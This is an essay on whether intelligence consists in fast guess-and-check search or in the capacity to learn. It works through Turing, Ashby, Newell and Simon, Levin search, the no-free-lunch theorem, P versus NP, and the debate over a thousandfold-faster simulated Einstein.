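# Is intelligence fast search, or does it consist in learning and understanding?

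## The two views and where they come from

Intelligence is, roughly, the ability to solve problems and reach goals in varied circumstances, and philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about what that ability consists of. The search view holds that intelligence consists in producing possible answers, testing them and keeping one that passes, so a mind that searches faster is more intelligent. The learning view holds that the capacity to learn and understand is itself part of intelligence, and that a mind without this capacity could not gain it by searching faster.

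Suppose a visitor has a ring of twenty keys and doesn't know which one opens her friend's front door. She tries one key after another until the lock turns. This is guess-and-check, a procedure that produces candidate answers, tests each one and stops when one passes. The generator (here, her habit of working round the ring) produces the candidates, and the checker (here, the lock) tests them. The search space is the set of all candidates the procedure could consider, here the twenty keys. A heuristic is a fallible rule about which candidates to try first or ignore. For example, she might try the brass keys first because the lock is brass, but this will slow her down if the key that fits is a steel copy.

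The visitor could get indoors sooner by moving her hands faster. This would be a speed-up, in which the same procedure runs faster and nothing else about it changes. She could also get in sooner by learning more about the keys. The friend who lives there picks the right key without searching, but nobody thinks him brilliant for remembering it. So to be plausible, the learning view has to be about the capacity to gain such knowledge and use it at unfamiliar doors, rather than about the stored knowledge itself.

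### Turing on search and education

Both ideas appear in *Intelligent machinery*, a 1948 report by the British mathematician Alan Turing. He suggested that intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search, and he named three. In an intellectual search, a person or a machine looks for an answer such as a proof. An evolutionary search looks for combinations of genes that survive. In a cultural search, a whole community finds new techniques and passes them on.

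But Turing also wrote that human intelligence can realise its potential only with suitable education, and that an isolated man develops no intellectual power. Most of his report is about teaching. He described "unorganised machines", networks of simple neuron-like parts with largely random connections, and asked whether outside interference mimicking education could organise them.

These claims are less opposed than they look, because search is something a thinker does, while learning is how the thinker becomes able to do it. The idea of a cultural search connects them. Schooling teaches pupils techniques that other people found by searching, which spares pupils from repeating the search.

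Two years later, Turing (1950) argued in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that machines were probably already fast enough to hold a convincing conversation, but needed the right program. He estimated that the parts of modern machines comparable to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He thought sixty programmers might write the program in fifty years if none of their work was wasted, but he preferred to build a simpler, childlike machine and teach it.

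The same paper includes a small search problem: find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can count up from 51 or pick numbers at random. Counting reaches the answer, 81, on the thirty-first try. But the answer has to be a square number, and a solver who notices this has only seven candidates and reaches 81 on the second try. That shortens the search about as much as working fifteen times faster would. Unlike extra speed, though, it helps only with puzzles that involve squares. Turing used the puzzle for another purpose, to compare orderly with random guessing.

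At each stage of a logical argument, the rules permit a great many valid next steps. Turing wrote that the choices among them "make the difference between a brilliant and a footling reasoner".

### Intelligence as selection

W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, put the case for search more boldly than Turing had. Ashby was a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. He argued that producing ideas is trivially easy. If the left and right turns of the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air are read as a code, they spell out a true equation of trigonometry more than a hundred thousand times a second. A child who doodles for long enough will write down the same equation, but this doesn't make him a mathematician, because he will write false equations just as readily. Ashby thought people admire a genius for rejecting the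 bad ideas. His proposed machine therefore had a source of random possibilities and a device that rejected them until one met its designer's conditions.

Ashby also measured selection in bits. Someone who chooses between two plumbers makes a one-bit selection. The secretary who then finds the chosen plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory makes a selection of 15.6 bits, because it takes that many halvings to get from 50,000 entries to one. The secretary selects the same plumber, but from a far larger set. A machine could likewise select from a larger set than its designer ever could, so Ashby concluded that its intelligence could exceed the designer's.

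This is about as strong as the search view gets, but Ashby's text supports it less than the slogan suggests. The child in his example learns from mathematical experience to stop writing false equations. Ashby also calculated that on very large problems a huge gain in speed changes almost nothing, whereas structure and prior knowledge can cut the work enormously. He expressly declined to ask about the "real" nature of intelligence, because he wanted answers to problems and did not much care what to call the thing that produced them.

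The definition remained in use without the disclaimer. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence*, an entry in an online dictionary of cybernetics, opens with "Appropriate selection" and Ashby's name. A companion entry, *Intelligence Amplification*, gives the example of a chess program that surpasses its programmer because it computes more alternatives, remembers its successes and failures better, and makes better and faster decisions. Because the example combines several improvements, it can't show what speed contributed.

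### Newell and Simon's heuristic search

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of Carnegie-Mellon University made the best-known statement that problem solving is search, after twenty years of writing problem-solving programs. According to a National Academy of Sciences memoir of Newell (2024), he had learned about heuristic, "the art of guided search", as a student at Stanford from the mathematician George Polya, whose book *How to Solve It* appeared in 1945.

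Newell and Simon proposed the heuristic search hypothesis in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, a lecture given in 1975 and printed the following year. It concerns "physical symbol systems", which are physical things, such as brains or computers, that store and change patterns representing objects or processes. They proposed that such a system solves a problem by generating symbol structures and progressively modifying them until one is a solution. In their account, stating a problem means specifying a generator, which produces possible solutions, and a test, which identifies actual ones. Chess has an easy test, checkmate, but nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves, so players must generate ordinary moves and evaluate them.

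They offered this as an empirical generalisation, as biologists once did with the claim that all living things consist of cells. Their evidence was their field's experience with programs, few of which had reached expert level at anything.

Newell and Simon concluded that search is fundamental to intelligent problem solving, but that the amount of search does not measure the intelligence on display. Take the equation *AX + B = CX + D*. One generator could substitute numbers for *X* until one worked, and they would not call it intelligent. A better generator subtracts *CX* from both sides, then subtracts *B*, then divides by *A − C*, and arrives at *X = (D − B)/(A − C)* without a wrong step. This generator has part of the test built into it, so it never produces most of the wrong candidates and searches far less. The number of possibilities tends to multiply with every step a solver looks ahead,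 and the task of intelligence is to keep that growth from exploding. Newell and Simon warned against relying on even the fastest computers to make up for a generator built with too little knowledge of the problem.

Chess was their other illustration. Programs of the time examined up to a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom explored over a hundred and played better. (They also thought brute-force chess an unpromising line of work, a judgement that later chess machines did not bear out.)

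Newell and Simon's account makes two assumptions that matter for the larger dispute. The first is that the search space contains information that can guide the search. If solutions were scattered at random, they argued, one searcher could be luckier than another but not more intelligent. The second is that resources are scarce. They set aside systems that could explore an exponentially growing tree without slowing down, and such a system would hardly need to choose well what to try next. This could mean either that good judgement is only a substitute for speed nobody has, or that intelligence is precisely what a limited being needs.

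Newell and Simon's most striking example also supports both views. The problem is whether 31 tiles, each two squares long, can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. Trying every arrangement would take what they called heavenly patience. But the missing corners are the same colour, so the board has two more squares of one colour than of the other. Since every tile covers one square of each colour, the tiles can't cover the board. This solution seems to replace search with understanding, but Newell and Simon immediately suggested that the solver may only have moved the search from possible tilings to possible ways of describing the board. They admitted that researchers knew very little about how that second search would work.

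### What each view has to claim

The strong search view combines two claims. The first is that all thinking is search, with learning as a search for better methods and understanding as the result of a finished search. The second is that faster search is therefore more intelligence. Newell and Simon come close to accepting the first claim, at least for problem solving, but their algebra example counts against the second, so the second does not automatically follow from the first. A weaker search view is only that solving problems takes some search, and that searching faster makes a mind more capable by an amount that depends on its generator and checker.

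On the strong learning view, intelligence is the capacity to learn and understand. Search is only a tool, so a machine that could search but never learn would have no intelligence, whatever problems it solved. On the weaker version, that capacity is one of several parts of intelligence. A machine that searched tirelessly but learned nothing would then be intelligent in one respect and deficient in another, and searching faster would not fix the deficiency.

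The two weak views are compatible, and it is hard to see why anyone would reject the weak search view. The open question is whether speed can substitute for learning. The strong search view would gain support if systems with a fixed generator and checker kept improving from speed alone, across many kinds of problem, until they matched systems that learn. It would lose support if slower systems that had learned kept beating much faster ones that had not. It would count heavily against the strong learning view if a system that cannot learn handled unfamiliar problems as well as any learner. The weak learning view would lose support if time were the only thing such a system ever lacked.

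A defender of the search view can always reply that learning is also a search, so its gains are gains from search. That may be right. But if every possible success counts as search, no finding could count against the view, and it would no longer follow that running the original procedure faster gives the same benefit as learning.

### Cause, evidence and constituent

Arguments for the learning view often shift between three claims: that learning causes intelligence, that it is evidence of intelligence, and that it is part of what intelligence is. For comparison, an oven's heat causes bread, the smell in the kitchen is evidence of it, and flour is part of it.

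Experiments can test the causal claim fairly directly. If researchers give extra schooling to some people and not to others like them, and the first group then solves unfamiliar problems better, learning has raised their ability. If the groups do equally well, or differ only on the material taught, that is evidence against the claim. Researchers can test the evidential claim by checking whether people who pick up new skills quickly also do well on other tests of ability. If fast learners do no better than anyone else, that is evidence against it.

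Neither result would establish that learning is part of intelligence rather than a way of producing it, just as a reliable link between hot ovens and loaves doesn't show that heat is an ingredient. Establishing that requires cases where learning and performance don't occur together. One such case would be a machine that answers every question as well as the best human experts but can't acquire new skills. If it has everything people wanted the word "intelligence" to describe, learning is not part of intelligence. If it fails whenever circumstances change because it can't learn, that is a good reason to include learning. The choice is partly about how to use a word, and Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion. However, whether a speed-up could replace learning doesn't depend on how we use the word.

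Turing's remarks on education are about what causes a mind to develop. His claim that an isolated man develops no intellectual power shows, at most, what a human mind needs in order to develop. If the sixty programmers he imagined had finished their work, their machine would have had an adult mind without being taught. That counts against the idea that an intelligent being must have been taught. It leaves open whether such a being must be able to learn, which is the claim the learning view depends on.

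The same three-way distinction applies to speed. A quick mind might be intelligent because it is quick, or its quickness might be a by-product of what makes it intelligent, such as better heuristics that leave it less to search through. Its answers would be fast in either case, so timing them would not show which is true.

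## How guess-and-check works and what extra speed buys

We can calculate how much speed it would take to replace a given piece of knowledge, even though timing an answer doesn't show whether speed or knowledge produced it. The calculation starts from the guess-and-check loop, in which a generator proposes candidates until one passes a checker.

The procedure also needs a rule for giving up. In *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, described a machine that tries whole numbers in turn until one passes a given test. It will find an answer if one exists and otherwise run for ever. He compared this to looking for a proof by going through every possible English essay. Real searchers have limited time, so the important measure is their chance of finding an answer within it.

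Let p be the chance that one guess is right, and suppose the guesses are independent. One guess fails with probability 1 − p, so n guesses all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. On average, it takes 1/p guesses to get one right.

If the visitor with twenty keys picked a key at random for every try, including keys that had already failed, p would be 1/20 and she would have a 64% chance of opening the door within twenty tries. If she tried each key only once, she would be certain to open it within twenty. But remembering which keys have failed only cuts her average from 20 tries to 10.5, and when the search space is far larger than the number of guesses, random guesses repeat so rarely that remembering the failed ones hardly helps.

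### A thousandfold speed-up

Suppose a procedure has time for 1,000 guesses, and a faster machine lets it make 1,000,000 in the same time.

| Chance that one guess is right (p) | Success after 1,000 guesses | Success after 1,000,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.996% | practically certain |
| 10^-6 | about 0.1% | about 63% |
| 10^-30 | 10^-27 | 10^-24 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The search view is strongest when p is one in a million, because extra speed then turns near-certain failure into probable success. If p is one in a hundred, the slower machine would succeed anyway, and the faster one would only succeed sooner.

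When p is 10^-30, the faster machine is a thousand times more likely to succeed, but it will still almost certainly fail. Even at a billion guesses a second, the average wait would be about 32 trillion years. A further thousandfold speed-up would cut this to 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe.

When p is zero, the generator never proposes the answer. A generator that produces only whole numbers will never solve *2X = 1*, however fast it runs. A defender of the search view can reply that a sensible designer would use a generator that eventually produces every candidate, as McCarthy's machine does. That rules out a p of zero, but it leaves each candidate with a tiny share of the guesses. A generator that types letters at random has about a one in 10^141 chance of producing a particular string of a hundred letters.

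### What learning is worth in the same terms

Suppose someone learns enough to raise p from 10^-30 to 10^-6. The average number of guesses needed falls from 10^30 to 10^6, which has the same effect as making the original procedure 10^24 times faster. Eight successive thousandfold speed-ups would be needed to match it.

Learning that much may be more feasible than it sounds, because the effects of knowledge multiply. Suppose the answer is a thirty-digit number. A blind guess has a 1 in 10^30 chance of being right. Someone who discovers a rule that fixes twenty-four of the digits has only a million candidates left. Each digit the rule fixes cuts the number of candidates by a factor of ten, so it helps as much as a tenfold speed-up.

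However, the rule has to change which candidates the searcher generates. If she uses it only to reject bad candidates, she still has to generate them all. McCarthy wrote that a property is useful mainly when it provides a new way of listing the things that have it. In Turing's number puzzle, for example, a solver who realises that the answer is a square saves time by listing squares. She would save much less by counting up from 51 and checking whether each number is a square.

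Knowledge can also do harm. If the rule gets a single digit wrong, p drops to zero and a blind guesser is more likely to succeed. The comparison also leaves out the work of finding the rule, which may have taken a long search, though it only had to be done once. *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence* (Rosa and Feyereisl, 2016) defines intelligence as the ability to acquire skills that narrow a search, diversify it and steer it towards promising areas. The paper treats intelligence as a tool for searching, but by its definition a mind that only searched faster would not be more intelligent.

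Feedback on near misses and quick hunches about what to try first can also help, though neither rules anything out. McCarthy complained that simple enumeration has "no concept of partial success". A lock with six ten-digit dials has a million combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most sixty tries. On hunches, David MacIver points out in *Intuition as search prioritisation* that the order in which a searcher checks candidates affects how long she takes and, if she doesn't have time to check them all, what she finds.

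A recent case from mathematics shows a change of approach succeeding where a longer search might not have. The problem is how many colours it takes to colour every point of a flat plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey proved that four are not enough, using a network of 1,581 points. OpenAI has since ruled out five as well, with a proof that any five-colouring would yield another of a more orderly kind, and that no colouring of that kind exists. Bill Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, writes that when he heard of the result he assumed OpenAI had searched cleverly for a larger network. He calls it a clear case of search reaching its limits. That is true at least of search among networks, but the AI system may still have searched among possible proofs, much as Newell and Simon suggested that the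 solver of the tile puzzle had searched among descriptions of the board.

### Looking further ahead

Many problems take a series of steps to solve. With 35 options at every step, a figure often used for chess, there are 35^4, or about 1.5 million, ways to take four steps and about 1.8 billion ways to take six. A thousandfold speed-up lets a program look about 1.9 steps further ahead (the solution to 35^x = 1,000), so a program that could look six steps ahead can now look almost eight.

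Game programs can do better with a method called alpha-beta pruning. Suppose a player has found a move that guarantees her at least a draw. If she then finds that her opponent has a winning reply to a second move, she can reject that move without looking at the other thirty-four replies. As it searches, the program tracks alpha, the best score the player can already guarantee, and beta, the best score her opponent will allow. It skips branches that can't affect the choice of move, so it chooses as well as a full search to the same depth would.

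How much the search skips depends on the order in which it examines moves. If it always tries the best move first, it needs to examine only one reply at roughly every other step. The number of positions in a search d steps deep then grows like 35^(d/2) rather than 35^d, so a thousandfold speed-up lets it search about 3.9 steps deeper.

The ideal order itself reduces the work by far more than that, by a factor of about 900 million at twelve steps. But a program that could always pick the best move first would not need to search. Real programs have to guess at the order, and the better they guess, the more they benefit from each gain in speed.

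### Levin's universal search

A theorem by the mathematician Leonid Levin seems to show that a searcher needs no knowledge of its problem. In a short 1973 paper, *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, Levin stated that every problem whose answers are quick to check has an algorithm that is as fast as any other, apart from a constant factor and a comparatively small amount of added time. The algorithm searches for a method of solving the problem instead of searching for the answer directly.

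*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) describes the procedure. It runs in rounds, each with twice as many computing steps as the last. It divides each round's steps among all possible computer programs, as if running them in parallel. A program l bits long gets a fraction 2^-l of the steps, so each additional bit halves its share. The programs are written in a code that keeps the shares from adding up to more than the whole. Whenever a program produces an answer, the procedure checks it and stops if the answer passes.

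Suppose the best program for the problem is l bits long and needs t steps, including the check. It finishes in the first round that has at least 2^l × t steps. The earlier rounds together take less time than that one, so the whole search takes about 2^l × t steps, give or take a small factor from rounding.

The factor 2^l stays the same however large the problem gets, because a program that colours maps is the same length for a map of ten countries as for a map of a thousand. So a fixed procedure that knows nothing about maps and never learns anything stays within a constant factor of the running time of the best possible map-colouring program. In principle, this strongly supports the search view, because enough speed could make up for any amount of ignorance.

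The factor is too large to be practical. A program of a hundred typed characters is about 800 bits long, and 2^800 is more than 10^240. A thousandfold speed-up lets the search reach programs only about ten bits longer in the same time, which is little more than one character. Smith (2006) ran into the same difficulty in *Mathematical definition of "intelligence" (and consequences)*. He constructed a universal intelligence that matches any other on sufficiently large problems, but conceded that the obvious ways of building it were useless because of their enormous constants.

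Chedid recalls a remedy that Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematics of prediction, proposed in 1985. People don't start from scratch with each new problem, and Solomonoff thought machines should likewise store their earlier solutions and refer to them in later programs. If an 800-bit routine gets a 20-bit name, the factor for finding it again falls from 2^800 to about a million. So when universal search is practical, it is because the machine has learned from past problems.

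Levin isn't convinced that the constant has to be large. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (2022), he observes that human brains evolved for jumping about in trees and yet manage to prove difficult theorems. He suspects they have an efficient and fairly universal way of guessing built in, though he admits this is only a feeling. No one knows whether some algorithm for these problems is so good that no rival could beat it tenfold, even on a selected infinite set of cases. If Levin is right, knowledge of particular subjects matters less than Solomonoff thought. But that wouldn't make speed more important, since Levin calls these brains very slow and credits them with a good way of guessing. He also describes the achievements he has in mind as the work of many minds immersed in a huge number of papers, so learning could explain them just as well.

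### When no method beats another

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, seems to support the opposite conclusion, because it implies that no way of searching is better than any other. Suppose each of three closed boxes may or may not contain a coin, and all eight possible arrangements are equally likely. A searcher opens the first box. Whatever she finds, the second box contains a coin in half of the remaining arrangements, and so does the third, so no rule for choosing between them can do better on average than choosing at random. The theorem extends this to any finite set of candidates and any scale of scores. Averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to candidates, all procedures that never test the same candidate twice do equally well after the same number of tests.

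In such a world learning would be useless, because nothing a searcher had seen would help her predict what she hadn't. Speed would still help, because a searcher who opens more boxes finds more coins. So the search view would be right about the value of speed under the theorem's conditions.

The theorem's conditions are nothing like those people face, because it gives equal weight to every assignment of scores, and almost all of these have no pattern. If boxes next to a full box are usually full too, a searcher who notices this will beat one who opens boxes at random. Newell and Simon had assumed that real search spaces contain this kind of information, and the theorem doesn't contradict them. It does show that a heuristic works only where it fits the problem, so nobody could design a learner that does better than chance on every problem.

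McCarthy reached a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. No machine can be as fast as every other on every problem, because a machine that always guesses 81 will be the fastest whenever the answer is 81. This is consistent with Levin's result, because his procedure only has to come within a constant factor of each other machine's speed, and that factor can be enormous.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

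Guess-and-check is worth doing only if recognising an answer is easier than producing one. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). An engineer at Facebook has to find 300 users who are all friends with one another. To check a proposed group, she looks up 44,850 pairs of people, which a computer can do almost instantly. To find such a group among only a thousand users, she might have to check more than 10^263 groups if she tries every possible one. According to Fortnow, nobody knows a significantly faster method.

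Computer scientists call a problem easy if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that are easy in this sense. NP is the class in which a "yes" comes with evidence that is easy to check, such as a list of 300 friends. Every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody has proved or disproved the reverse. If P equals NP, there is an efficient way to find any answer that is easy to check.

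Fortnow believes that P and NP are different but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, now feels for the first time that a proof may not be far off, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*.

If P and NP differ, some problems have no method that is fast in every case, and learning can't produce a method that doesn't exist. This would limit learners as well as searchers, though the limit might be loose. In *Hardness of Search Problems*, Levin notes that the worst cases may be extremely rare, and that researchers have found algorithms that are fast on average for a great many of these problems. Fortnow adds that an algorithm that is efficient in the mathematical sense could still be too slow to use.

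Beliefs about which searches are unavoidable can also turn out to be wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis, as The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* explains it, is that computers can solve some problems only by trying nearly every possible answer. The researchers who proposed it were helping to organise an independent review of the claims. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer* describes the claims as being for faster algorithms, which would not settle whether P equals NP. If the claims hold up, the savings will come from a better method, which slow machines can use as well as fast ones.

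### When the checker is slow, wrong or missing

The discussion so far has assumed that guesses can be checked quickly and reliably, which is a strong assumption. Eurasia Review describes a search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units in March 2003, and anyone with the data could confirm its length. Other researchers took until May 2004 to show that no shorter route existed, using the equivalent of about 85 years of work by a single computer. A searcher can easily check whether one route is shorter than another, but she may find the shortest route long before she can confirm that it is the shortest.

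A slow checker also limits how much a faster generator helps. If it takes a second to think of a bread recipe and a day to bake and taste the loaf, someone who thinks a thousand times faster will still test about one recipe a day. She would do better to learn which recipes aren't worth baking.

If the checker is unreliable, extra speed delivers an answer sooner but doesn't make it more likely to be right. Suppose each guess is right with probability p, and the checker accepts every right answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability e. The first answer it accepts is then right with probability p / (p + (1 − p)e), however fast the guesses are made. With p at one in a million and e at one in a thousand, this is about 0.1%. If learning raises p to one in a thousand, about half of the accepted answers will be right. The same calculation applies when someone draws many answers from a language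 model and has a second program pick one.

Even a checker that makes no mistakes may be checking the wrong statement. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published AI-written proofs of a statement related to P versus NP, along with versions for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line. According to 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report, Lean had verified every step in Anthropic's 73,000 lines. But Lean doesn't check whether the theorem written in its language is the one the paper claims to prove. A mathematician has to read the definitions to confirm that.

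Some problems have no agreed test. McCarthy called a problem well-defined if there is a test for proposed solutions, and he acknowledged that not every worthwhile problem is well-defined. There may be many more or less satisfactory answers, and no way to decide in a reasonable time whether a given answer could be improved. A writer who works a thousand times faster can produce a thousand essays on friendship while someone else writes one, but she then has to judge which is best. She could use her own taste as the test, but to improve her taste by guess-and-check she would need another test to tell good taste from bad, and the same question would arise about that test. At some point the standard has to come from outside guess-and-check, whether from evolution, teachers or what happens when other people read the essays.

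## What a thousandfold faster mind would achieve

A copy of a human mind would already have such standards, along with everything else the person had learned, so it is a much better candidate for a speed-up than a machine that types letters at random. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) asked what a copy of Einstein's mind would achieve if it ran a thousand times faster than the original. The cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed his answer on his blog.

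### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

The argument began over language models. Pinker had written that "general intelligence" is a meaningless concept. He would define intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, and he concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition, but he thought nearly everyone would call a machine superintelligent if it said whatever Einstein would say while thinking a thousand times faster.

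If the machine started with the physics Einstein knew in 1904, Aaronson wrote, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. The timing is about right, since Einstein completed general relativity eleven years later, in 1915, and a thousandth of eleven years is about four days. In a year the machine would have whatever thoughts Einstein would have had in a thousand years at his peak. It could do this by simulating his brain neuron by neuron, which is possible in principle if thinking is a kind of computation. Aaronson added fast copies of the mathematicians John von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan, of Jane Austen and of Pinker himself, and asked whether they wouldn't soon dominate the world's intellectual life.

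He didn't expect anyone to build AI this way. He was arguing that if something would plainly count as superintelligence, whether anyone can build it is a question for engineers, not philosophers.

Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein had gone wrong in quantum physics, and his remedy for the threat of nuclear war was a world government. Pinker didn't think a machine that gave such advice in seconds rather than years would deserve to be called superintelligent. In his view brilliance is a set of mechanisms that do particular things in particular ways, and running them faster won't make them do anything else.

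This is a good objection to the idea that speed would make Einstein wise about everything, but it doesn't apply to the claim about physics. Mateus Araújo, a reader of the blog, replied that relativity in a couple of hours would be enough for him. The other people on Aaronson's list also have some of the talents Einstein lacked.

### A thousand times faster, or a rounding error?

Pinker also argued that the number of possible scientific theories must grow exponentially with their complexity, so searching them a thousand times faster would be "a rounding error" in the time it takes to find a correct one. The search has to explore the tiny part of the space where true theories are likely to lie, and he thought this depends on the quality of an intelligence and not just its speed. Another reader, John Lawrence Aspden, objected that the speed-up wouldn't be a rounding error, because the search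 would run a thousand times faster.

Both can be right. A thousandfold speed-up saves 99.9% of the time, but a long enough search, like the one-in-10^30 guess in the previous section, would still take longer than the age of the universe. A search that would otherwise take ten years would finish in under four days. So we can't say what a speed-up is worth until we know roughly how long the search would take without it.

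We do know that Einstein wasn't trying theories of gravity at random, because however many are possible, he found general relativity within eleven years of 1904. Aaronson accused Pinker of a "switcheroo" on this point. Aaronson had first assumed a machine as good as Einstein at finding shortcuts through the space of theories, and only then sped it up. He didn't give the machine better shortcuts than Einstein's because he wanted to avoid assuming anything that might be impossible, and Einstein had shown that his own level of ability was possible.

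I think this answer succeeds as a reply to Pinker, but it gives the strong search view very little support. The speed-up is valuable because Einstein was so good at generating ideas, and much of that ability came from his training and years of thinking about physics.

The copy would also keep learning. To develop general relativity, Einstein had to master the geometry of curved spaces, which he hadn't needed in 1905. Suppose the engineers reset the simulation to its 1904 state at the end of every simulated day. It would still think a thousand times faster than Einstein, but it would forget any geometry it had learned that day, so it would reach general relativity only if it could work out the theory in a single simulated day. The fast Einstein is impressive partly because he learns fast, so we can't use the example to judge what fast search would achieve without learning.

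### Davis's mediocre scientist

Davis proposed running the experiment instead on a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejects special relativity, atoms, the kinetic theory of heat and Darwinian evolution. He expected that a thousandfold speedup would lead this scientist to produce thousands of mediocre papers and no great breakthroughs. Davis also thought that the scientist and Einstein might not have differed much on a measure such as IQ, so what the scientist lacked need not be something such tests measure.

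In terms of the success formula, the man's chance of guessing right is zero. He is sure that there are no atoms, so his generator never produces a theory that depends on them, and thinking a thousand times faster leaves his chance at zero. His checker fails too, because he would reject the right theory even if a colleague handed it to him.

Over a thousand years, Aaronson's simulated Einstein might change his mind if the evidence became strong enough, but that evidence would have to come from laboratories that ran no faster than before. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a study of how much an AI could gain by improving itself, quotes the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Aaronson considers it an advantage that his simulated Einstein would never get old. If Planck was right, this would be a handicap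 for a simulated scientific community, because its most stubborn members would never die of old age.

Davis inferred that Aaronson must also be wrong about Einstein. This doesn't follow, because a good generator could gain much from speed even if a bad one gains little. Davis himself granted that a fast Einstein might have produced his great papers of 1905 within a day and general relativity within a week. His argument is stronger when he says that nobody can be confident how much more Einstein would have produced afterwards.

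Davis made the same argument about novels. A fast Jane Austen might have written *Pride and Prejudice* in a few minutes, but a great novel draws on a lifetime of experience, and a second run of the machine might not produce *Emma*, let alone *Middlemarch*. Aaronson supposed that it did produce a thousand more novels, and that a jury of literary scholars thought them as good as hers or better, and asked Davis, "What then?" This is a fair question about what we should call such a machine, but it assumes that the machine would write the novels, which Davis doubted.

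### One Einstein or many physicists

Einstein lived for forty years after finishing general relativity, which gives us some evidence of what he would have done with more time. *Einstein-Years*, a theoretical physicist's blog post replying to Aaronson, describes how Einstein spent those years. He explored the consequences of his theory and posed problems that deepened other people's understanding of quantum mechanics. Then he spent decades on a unified theory of physics and, as far as the blogger knows, made no useful progress.

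The blogger attributes Einstein's later lack of success to the limits of his particular genius rather than to old age. His background, temperament and interests were right for relativity, but what he built on it eventually led him towards a theory that wasn't going to work. On this account, a physicist's genius always suits some problems and not others, so even the greatest physicist would eventually stop making discoveries if he had a thousand years.

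One life is weak evidence for that. Einstein's decades of failed work on a unified theory show that finding one would have taken him longer than he had, but not whether he needed another ten years or another ten million. A mind a thousand times faster would get through ten years of thought in less than four days. Still, his failure makes it harder to assume that the second thousand months of his thought would have been as good as the first hundred.

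*Einstein-Years* nevertheless reaches Aaronson's conclusion. It argues that a century of physicist-years produced the Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles, which a century of Einstein-years wouldn't have done. The machine should therefore simulate a population of scientists in which new geniuses keep appearing. In his answer to Davis, Aaronson had similarly replaced his lone Einstein with a community of great thinkers.

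A population might succeed where one very fast person fails, because its members think in different ways. Suppose only one physicist in a hundred has a way of thinking that could ever solve a certain problem. A physicist chosen at random then has a 1% chance of solving it, even with unlimited speed, and so does a group of a thousand identical copies of him. But if three hundred physicists think in independently different ways, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them can solve it (1 − 0.99^300). The real gain would be smaller, because physicists read the same textbooks and share some blind spots.

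However, simulating a population of theorists doesn't fully restore Aaronson's argument. During the century that produced the Standard Model, physicists also built particle accelerators, which the simulated theorists wouldn't have. Comparing Einstein-years with physicist-years changes both the thinkers and the data, so it can't show that more varied thinkers would have been enough.

The blogger concludes that "brute force eventually triumphs". Perhaps it does, but "eventually" can mean billions of years.

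### More time and more people

Extra speed, unlike extra people, increases what Yudkowsky calls serial causal depth, the number of steps that can happen one after another. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, because the later invention needed the earlier one. He also notes that Intel hasn't doubled its research staff to bring out new chips twice as fast. He infers that Intel expects its most valuable discoveries to depend on ones it hasn't made yet.

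Brains have little of this kind of depth because a neuron can fire only about a hundred times a second. Whatever a person does in one second therefore takes at most about a hundred successive steps, even with billions of neurons working in parallel. Yudkowsky estimated that a 2013 computer processor could perform about 10^14 successive steps in a day.

A thousand ordinary Einsteins working separately for a year from 1904 would do a thousand years of thinking, the same as the fast Einstein. But they would probably all discover the same thing, special relativity, and none would reach general relativity, which took another decade of building on earlier results. They could do better by dividing up the work, but only where its parts don't depend on one another.

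### Vinge's fast dog and Bostrom's three forms

Searching deeper doesn't help a mind that can't take the first step towards an insight. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether it would ever arrive at a human insight. The implied answer is no, and it's hard to disagree. The dog would have its thoughts about food and other dogs much sooner, but it still wouldn't think about algebra.

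Davis's scientist could in principle learn relativity and would then get a great deal out of his speed, but the dog couldn't learn it at all. This comparison is the best argument so far for the learning view, because the two minds could be equally fast and equally ignorant of relativity and still differ in something most people would call intelligence. The example is imagined, though, and relies on our confidence about what dogs can't learn.

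The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar distinction in his book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, describes his three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and does best on tasks they can split between them. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all, as people can do work that other animals can't. It needn't be faster than a person.

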